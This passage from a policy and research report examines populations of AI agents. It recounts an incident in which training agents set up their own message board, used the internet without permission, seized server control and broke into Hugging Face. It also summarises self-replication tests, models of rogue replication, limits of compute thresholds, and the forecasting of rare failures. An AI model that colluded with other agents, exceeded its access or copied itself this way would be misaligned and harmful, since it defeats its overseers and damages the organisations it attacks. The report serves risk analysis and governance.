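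The damage was considerable. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from control of one server process to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The same report gives the dates on which people noticed something wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
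| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file |
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
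| 7–8 July | Cyber evaluations resume, and agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In early July, the leaders handling incidents did not understand that a message board existed or why it mattered. Staff had repaired the outage and closed the flaws behind it, but someone had to connect events from many separate runs to see that a group had formed.

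Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and they relied on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data lacked a small part of the communication between the agents they were investigating. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say their report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

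Both models in the Hugging Face incident were frontier models, so the incident is evidence about how groups of agents behave but does not show that weak agents are dangerous. The published accounts of DseWiki do not name the model involved, but the agents came from a frontier developer's training runs, so that case also provides little evidence about weak agents. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 472* that agents become more likely to create their own ways of communicating as models improve. If he is right, weaker agents would be less likely to form such groups unprompted.

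The coordination may also have been less spontaneous than it looks. OpenAI trained the internal model while agents were already leaving notes for one another, so the model may have learned to look for a message board. Willison suggests a similar explanation for how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. If so, every instance would have started with the same habit, and a small model could in principle learn such a habit in training too.

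OpenAI reports that the internal model carried out the main chain of attack, but a GPT-5.6 Sol agent later reproduced one of the techniques, and another used a credential it found on the message board. An agent can thus benefit from a discovery it might never have made. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is a frontier model, and a much weaker agent might not have understood the technique well enough to repeat it.

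### Can agents copy themselves?

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, separately tests the skills an agent needs to replicate without help, in four areas: obtaining resources such as a computer, copying a model's parameters out of their secure location, setting up the model and its scaffold on new hardware, and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a frontier model, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. These separate scores can overstate an agent's ability to replicate, because it must complete every step to do so.

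In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence at once. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead.

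| Model | Type | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Frontier, February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier, March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
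| Claude Opus 4 | Frontier, May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Frontier, August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |

These are the most direct results on sub-frontier agents. Qwen3.6-27B can run on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, yet it matched GPT-5.4 and beat the frontier models of the previous year. The samples are too small to rank the open-weight models reliably. Refusals would matter if an agent acted on its own initiative, but would do little to stop a malicious operator, who can reword the request or remove the refusal training from an open-weight model.

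A population also needs copies that can make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first server. Its copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server, and their copies in 6% of attempts on a third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each, but copies that can keep trying would do better. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes of a single instruction. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment.

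The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each server had a single simple flaw, no layers of defence and login details in an unusually convenient place, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Outside the test, an agent would also have to find machines with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main obstacle. Their test measured what agents can do when told to, not whether they would try it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute saw success rates on its own replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but reported no spontaneous attempts.

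### When does a replicating population grow?

A population grows when its members add copies faster than they disappear. Let b be the average number of new copies that each agent makes per day, and d the rate at which people shut agents down, per agent per day. If both stay constant, a population that starts with N₀ agents has this expected size after t days:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

With b = 0.20 and d = 0.15, the population grows by about 5% a day and doubles in roughly 14 days, so a hundred agents would become almost 15,000 after 100 days. If d rises to 0.25, the population halves every 14 days and would probably die out within 100 days. At this higher rate, the average agent lasts four days and makes 0.8 copies of itself, compared with almost seven days and 1.33 copies at the lower one. The population grows only if the average agent makes more than one copy in its lifetime.

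When there are few agents, chance affects whether they survive. Even with b = 0.20 and d = 0.15, a single agent's line of copies has a 75% chance of dying out, because its first few members may be shut down before they copy themselves. If ten agents start separately, the chance that every line dies out is only about 6%. A few failed escapes would therefore be poor evidence that a larger escape would also fail.

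The success rates in the replication tests are not enough to calculate b, which also depends on how often an agent finds a suitable target. As an invented example, suppose an agent tries 20 servers a day, one server in 1,000 has both the right chips and a flaw that the agent can exploit, and a third of attempts on those servers succeed. The agent then makes about 0.007 copies a day. Without any shutdowns, the population would take more than three months to double, and it would shrink if people shut down more than one agent in 150 each day. A model that succeeds a third of the time in a laboratory could therefore still fail to spread.

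Constant rates are also a simplification. If defenders can shut down at most 500 agents a day, each agent is less likely to be shut down as the population grows. With b = 0.20, a group of 2,000 adds 400 agents a day, so the defenders can eliminate it, while a group of 3,000 adds 600 and keeps growing. Any group above 2,500 outgrows the defenders, even if its agents are no more capable than those in a smaller group.

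### The population threshold in *Ecology of AI Agents*

Collaboration could produce a threshold in a different way. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population whose members break into computers to add more agents. If each agent works alone, its chance of success does not depend on how many others there are, so adding agents increases gains and losses in the same proportion. If the agents work together, a larger group has a better chance of success. A small population may then die out while a larger population of the same agents grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

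In the collaborative version, all N agents make one joint attempt in each period of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the population disappears in every period whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected change is:

τ × dN/dt = N × [κp(N) − μ]

The population grows when p(N), the probability that the joint attempt succeeds, is greater than μ/κ. For example, if κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the attempt must succeed more than 20% of the time.

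To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching sequences of actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor and solves a constant fraction of the cases that remain. They also assume that N agents do N times as much useful work as one. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, it follows that:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

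The number β, which they call the collaboration gain, determines how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population threshold:

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the main example, a developer tests a group of 16 agents, which succeeds 10% of the time. The group would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow, so the developer would see it shrink. With β = 0.035, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, from 90% to 88%. But these reductions compound with each doubling, and a group of more than about 463 agents would grow.

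The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the effect of different forms of teamwork, and the other rows below follow from their formula:

| Change to the example | Population threshold |
|---|---|
| None | About 463 |
| β is 0.069 | About 88 |
| β is 0.025 | About 1,780 |
| Growth requires a 30% success rate | About 21,000 |
| Useful work rises more slowly than the number of agents | About 1,714 |
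| Useful work levels off in large groups | About 550 |
| Large groups get in their own way | Growth only between about 761 and 2,610 |

The values 0.025 and 0.069 are the lowest and highest estimates that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test did not involve creating new agents. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. In the table, defenders who raise the required success rate from 20% to 30%, by shutting agents down faster or making each break-in less useful, multiply the threshold by about 45.

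The model's weakest assumption is that one success adds agents in proportion to the existing population. That could happen if the group found a flaw that every member could use on a different machine. But if each success opens a single cluster with room for 50 agents, a joint attempt adds at most 50, however large the group is. With losses of 10% per period, the population could not stay above 500, so there would be no runaway growth. The model also ignores that suitable machines would become harder to find as agents took over the easy ones.

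The formula for p(N) probably overestimates the success rate of weak agents. It approaches 100% as N grows, but the success rate of identical copies can level off much lower, as it does with repeated tries. If the success rate never exceeds 10% and growth requires 20%, the group will not grow at any size. The growth model therefore strengthens the case for concern most when agents can already succeed occasionally, as several of the open-weight models did against easy targets.

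### Could authorities starve a rogue population?

In 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* examined whether agents outside human control could build a large population, and found no decisive barrier. At the time, no single test had shown agents both breaking into machines and copying themselves. The paper argued that agents could earn money through online fraud, use it to get chips, and spread across many small hidden clusters that authorities would struggle to find. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy has since stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI, under its framework, no longer holds back releases because of it.

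One objection to METR's analysis is that authorities could restrict the agents' access to compute and money. Cloud providers can ask for identification, banks can freeze accounts and chip sellers can question large orders. These measures could shrink the population without catching every agent. In the example with 0.20 new copies and 0.15 shutdowns per agent per day, they would need to prevent slightly more than a quarter of new copies.

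Money would be a serious constraint for a population of agents that had to pay for its own computing. At $1 to $2 an hour per chip, running 10,000 agents on one chip each would cost $88 million to $175 million a year. Sharing chips would reduce the cost, but the agents would still have to earn and move large sums while investigators looked for them. Less capable agents would probably earn less and make more mistakes when hiding the money.

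The objection is weaker if agents steal what they need. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways they could do this, including running agents on stolen accounts and installing open-weight models on hacked machines. Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and servers, so freezing a bank account would not have stopped them.

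A population of agents running on hacked machines is limited by how quickly the owners notice. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If owners removed half of the agents every ten days at a constant rate, about 7% would disappear each day, and each agent would need to copy itself only once every two weeks to keep the population from shrinking. Owners might notice an AI model sooner than an ordinary intruder, because it occupies expensive chips and copying it can require moving more than 100 gigabytes of data, but such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI.

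A rogue frontier agent would have to take its own parameters from its developer and might need specialised hardware to run them. If it relied on the developer's servers instead, the developer could cut it off. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and smaller ones run on a single chip. METR's conclusion is therefore most plausible for a capable open-weight model on stolen hardware, where controls on payments and cloud accounts are least effective. Air and colleagues think that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips today, but they expect that fraction to rise as capable models get smaller.

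## What do training-compute thresholds miss?

Every compute threshold in current AI law applies to the compute used to develop a model. The thresholds don't count the copies people run afterwards or the compute those copies use. This omission matters little if training compute reliably identifies the models that could do serious harm, but it matters more if models well below the thresholds are becoming capable of it.

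### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties for developers above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Keep documentation, respect copyright, summarise the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force |
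| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents; large developers also need a risk plan | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers need a safety plan and must report incidents | Signed December 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must prove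 it.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. In July 2026, the EU delayed many of the Act's other rules but left the systemic-risk duties on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

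Under California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get approval before release.

SB 53's definition of a catastrophe is poorly suited to populations of agents. The harm must involve a frontier model and arise from "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A million frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, but they would meet the definition only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. If the agents ran on a small model, the definition would not apply. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving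 smaller models but does not require it. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

### Computation that the rules do not count

Take again the 8-billion-parameter model, whose training used about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and suppose that people now run a million instances of it. If every instance writes 50 tokens a second, together they use:

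2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 50 × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At that rate they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 145 days, and no threshold counts any of it.

The estimate of 145 days is probably too long for agents, because the rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention to earlier text, which takes more computation as an agent's history grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts this extra computation at 2 × layers × width × context length for each token. A model of this size might have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With 262,000 tokens of history, the extra computation is about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, more than four times the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in the simple estimate. The population would then use 10²⁵ FLOP in about 27 days.

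However, a large total does not make a population dangerous. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, running a frontier model often takes far more computation than training it, so any popular service would eventually pass the same figure. Unlike extra training, which improves every copy of a model, this computation does not add capability, so a million instances that draft emails are no more capable on day 145 than on day one. The example therefore shows only that a training total does not measure how much a model is used, and leaves open whether anyone could usefully meter that use.

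The EU's count also leaves out some of the computation behind a small model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The European Commission does not require the developer to count the computation that trained the parent. If the parent writes private training data for the student, the developer must count the computation used to generate it, including any data it discards, but this adds fairly little. If a parent with 200 billion parameters wrote a trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, that would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP and raise the student's total to about 1.1 × 10²⁴, still only a ninth of the threshold. The total would be the same however capable the parent was.

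Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The Commission's guidelines partly address reuse by requiring developers who build on existing parameters to count the computation that produced them. Heavy inference is harder to address because it requires no further training.

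### How far can inference lift a small model?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference scaling could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training. As a rule of thumb, Ord raises the increase in inference to the power 0.7:

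Equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute would be far below the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model above California's.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. The research that Ord cites gives a range from 0.5 to 1, which for the 8-billion-parameter model implies:

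| Exponent | Extra inference needed to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | To match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 193 times | About 19,300 times |
| 0.7 | 43 times | About 1,150 times |
| 1 | 14 times | 139 times |

An operator could easily afford 43 times the usual inference on an important task, but paying for 19,300 times the usual amount would make sense only for a few very valuable tasks.

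The formula also assumes that extra inference keeps helping. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more computation brings no improvement. For example, having more copies of a model repeat a task doesn't help if none of them can do it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. But developers were already raising the plateaus quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without levelling off on the test that Ord cites. Inference helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time. It would help less with judging whether a stranger is about to become suspicious.

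Heavy inference also reduces the number of agents an operator can run. Ord points out that a developer who uses 100 times as much inference on each task can serve only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. An operator with enough hardware for 100,000 ordinary instances could therefore run only about 2,300 if each used 43 times the computation. Running a very large population of greatly improved agents would take far more hardware. Ord expects that heavy inference would make open-weight models less dangerous overall, because every user would have to pay for it. The threat to thresholds comes first from someone who spends heavily on a few important tasks.

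Ord considers two fixes and finds problems with both. Regulators could add inference compute to the total, but then the same model could be exempt for one customer and regulated for another who ran it for longer. Alternatively, they could keep the high threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would make the rules more complicated, and the 8-billion-parameter model would still fall slightly below the lower threshold.

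### What small models can already do

Small models are also improving without extra inference. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) found that the model size needed to average 35% across six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions fell about tenfold in a year. Puri, a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, used data on more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. For each date, Puri defined the size needed for a given average as the 25th percentile among models that had passed it, so a quarter of those models were smaller.

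An average of 35% is a modest standard, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Developers can also tune models to do well on familiar tests, as Puri acknowledges, so the fall in size may overstate the improvement in real work. Even so, the trend held on each of the six tests, and Meta's Llama models improved at every size.

Puri also estimated how much computing power a criminal would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes. Puri based the scale of these campaigns on past cases, including automated posting about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri split each campaign into its posts, images, audio clips and emails, then measured the computation needed to generate each kind with models of under 30 billion parameters. Simulations varied uncertain quantities such as model size and image resolution.

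A single Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover much of the estimated compute range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. All the models would fall below the EU's threshold, and US export controls did not restrict either chip.

These figures cover only the cost of the campaigns, not their chance of success. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for all of them. The best evidence that they are comes from experiments on persuasion. In one that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and as persuasive as many larger models. But besides persuasive writing, a campaign's operator needs accounts, an audience and a way to collect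 any money.

Puri's study is better evidence about weak models than about large populations. The Brexit campaign consisted of about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. If a post takes 50 tokens, one instance writing 50 tokens a second could produce 100,000 posts in about 28 hours. Puri cites this case to argue that a campaign need not be large to have an impact, although it is uncertain how many votes the posts changed. A threshold on the number of agents would also have missed this campaign, just as a training-compute threshold does. The simulated harms, serious crimes and political interference, also fall well short of the mass casualties in California's definition.

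### Would a lower threshold help?

A cap on access to computing power low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would stop much ordinary business and research first. Puri tested such controls, which are a version of lowering the training-compute thresholds until they cover small models. The comparison used five ordinary tasks: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each needed more computation than any of the campaigns. One biomedical experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

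This comparison covers all kinds of computation, so it does not directly show what would happen if a law lowered its training threshold. The European Commission provides better evidence. It estimated that eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters each took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A threshold low enough to cover the 8-billion-parameter model would be only slightly above this range, and it would apply systemic-risk duties to many models, most of which do routine work.

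A lower threshold would also soon be out of date. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. If that continued for three years, an ability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 4.6 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower figure is below the threshold at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

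The existing laws are more likely to move in the opposite direction, because they are meant to follow the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. EU law defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

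An update to the threshold would presumably raise it, which would make sense if regulators want to concentrate on a few leading developers. But a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers does not become safer when a better model appears. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, some models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though they would be as capable as before.

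### The case for keeping thresholds

Ord, citing 2024 work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, says training-compute thresholds are meant to single out the few potentially dangerous systems while leaving most models unregulated. Used this way, a threshold is an easy-to-apply first filter that lets regulators spend their limited time examining the models above it. Supporters don't claim that training compute measures danger precisely.

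Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They also plan large training runs in advance, so they know before they start whether a model will exceed the threshold. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable approach for now. Capability tests would be more informative, but developers can't run them before the model exists.

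Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes scoring each model on 13 factors, with training compute contributing only 7% of the total. The others include autonomy, openness, deceptiveness and the computation needed to run the model. This is partly because compute figures miss groups of agents and repeated use of small models. But regulators would give up a measure that is easier to agree on, since they and developers could argue at length about a score for deceptiveness. Adding the factors together could also hide a serious danger, because the highest possible score for autonomy would contribute only 1.1 points out of 10.

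Later defenders of training-compute thresholds accept that other measures are needed alongside them. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues want thresholds to be accompanied by capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues, who propose a detailed method for measuring training compute under the AI Act, treat enforcement during inference as an unsolved problem. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but do not govern what happens once a model is in use.

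This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because further review can clear those models. It is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold usually gets no further review, however many instances of it people run.

### Can the EU act on a model's reach?

The AI Act gives the Commission one way to regulate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, it can designate a model as posing systemic risk if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a high-impact model. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII sets out the criteria. An introductory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says they include the "number of business and end users" and the model's level of autonomy.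 The wording therefore allows the Commission to consider how widely people use a model, so a small model with very many users could qualify.

A developer could still challenge such a decision. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which rely on this definition, a developer can disprove systemic risk by showing that a model lacks those capabilities. The developer of a popular but weak model could make the same argument. However, Article 51 mentions impact as an alternative to capabilities, and a Commission summary says the duties apply to the "most advanced or most impactful" models. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide.

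User numbers are also a poor guide to the number of agents. An operator who runs 60,000 instances may count as one user, and so may a person who asks a chatbot one question a week. The developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people run it. The criterion works best for an uncoordinated population in which thousands of businesses depend on the same model and could suffer from the same flaw, and is least useful against a single operator with a very large number of agents.

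Even a successful designation would place the duties on the developer rather than on the operators. A developer that hosts its model can correct a flaw for everyone at once or cut off a dangerous customer, but it can't do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year but had given further work on the systemic-risk criteria lower priority. The scientific panel was appointed in June. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members have contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Both companies develop frontier models, which the compute threshold is already designed to cover.

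## What does testing one agent at a time miss?

A dangerous-capability evaluation can catch a model that a training-compute threshold misses, because it measures what the model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But testers nearly always measure one agent working alone on one task for a limited time. A population of agents differs from that single agent in several ways, most of which make the test result more reassuring than it should be.

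### The steps of an evaluation

Testers start from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, expert probing, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. That question covers an operator with 60,000 instances if testers count the instances as resources. But it doesn't cover 5,000 well-meaning operators whose agents cause harm together, because none of them is a threat actor.

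The testers then choose tasks. For cyber attacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used 71 short hacking exercises and two simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test is easier than a real attack in some ways, because the networks are small and undefended and AISI gives the agent its initial access. But the fixed target also makes it harder, since an operator with many agents can try thousands of targets and only has to get into the least protected one.

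In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a simple scaffold, in which the agent works in a loop and summarises its own history when that grows too long. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what each model can do. After release, thousands of people look for better scaffolds, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a good one spreads freely once someone has found it.

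Testers also limit the agent's compute and number of attempts. In AISI's cyber tests, the agent gets up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at an exercise (100 million for The Last Ones) and five attempts at each task. Five attempts reveal little about rare successes. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing all five, but an operator who can make 10,000 attempts would expect about 100 successes.

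Scoring can also hide rare successes. In one analysis, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two attempts. Excluding lucky one-offs is sensible for comparing models, but a malicious operator may need only one success. A task that an agent solves 5% of the time would meet this standard in only about 2% of evaluations. Averages can hide rare successes too. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones, while the best single run in the same AISI study completed 22.

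Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold in its safety policy, above which the model needs stronger protections. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, so the result is the same whether people will run a thousand copies or a hundred million.

### Failures too rare for the test

Developers also test how often a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The test therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n.

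A million agents that each do ten tasks a day do 10 million tasks. At a failure rate of 0.1%, they would produce 10,000 failures a day. Lowering that figure by testing alone soon becomes impractical. The last column assumes $10 a trial, about the average cost of one of AISI's long cyber runs:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Cost of the test |
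|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | $3 million |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | $300 million |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. They hold only if the tasks people give the agents resemble those in the test.

### Forecasting from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model that refuses a dangerous request every time in a test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Their method uses these small chances, which researchers can often calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

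Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest chances, so the method extrapolates from those. Jones and colleagues found that if the highest chance among n requests is written as 10⁻ᵏ, k tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the highest chance is one in a million among 100 requests (k = 6) and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests (k = 4), each tenfold increase multiplies k by two-thirds. The forecast is then about one in 460 for 10,000 requests and one in 60 for 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

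Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very risky. If each of 500,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 99%.

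However, their deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests. Going from 3,000 trials to a year's work by a million agents means extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking for something new.

In a later test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. These had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, so the result is direct evidence about small models. Such forecasts can fail because a small test may miss a whole kind of input. If one task in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model misbehave, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90%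 chance of including none, but a million agents doing ten tasks a day would meet about 1,000 such tasks a day.

Other methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and correcting for the difference. This can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a small probability into a chain of larger ones that are easier to measure. For example, a one-in-1,000 event becomes three successive one-in-ten steps. But they caution that their probabilities apply to an artificial mix of prompts and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

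OpenAI has tested models in conditions closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast their rates after release. They later checked the forecasts against real traffic. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. If each task counts as one message, a behaviour at that limit would still occur 50 times a day among a million agents doing ten tasks a day each.

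The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which concerned its habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Unrealistic tools could cause such differences, which is a particular concern for agents because they work largely by using tools. In a separate trial with coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, and the results became almost indistinguishable from real runs. But replaying old work can only recreate situations that have already occurred. A replay would not have included the message board that OpenAI's agents set up before the Hugging Face breach unless earlier agents had built one too.

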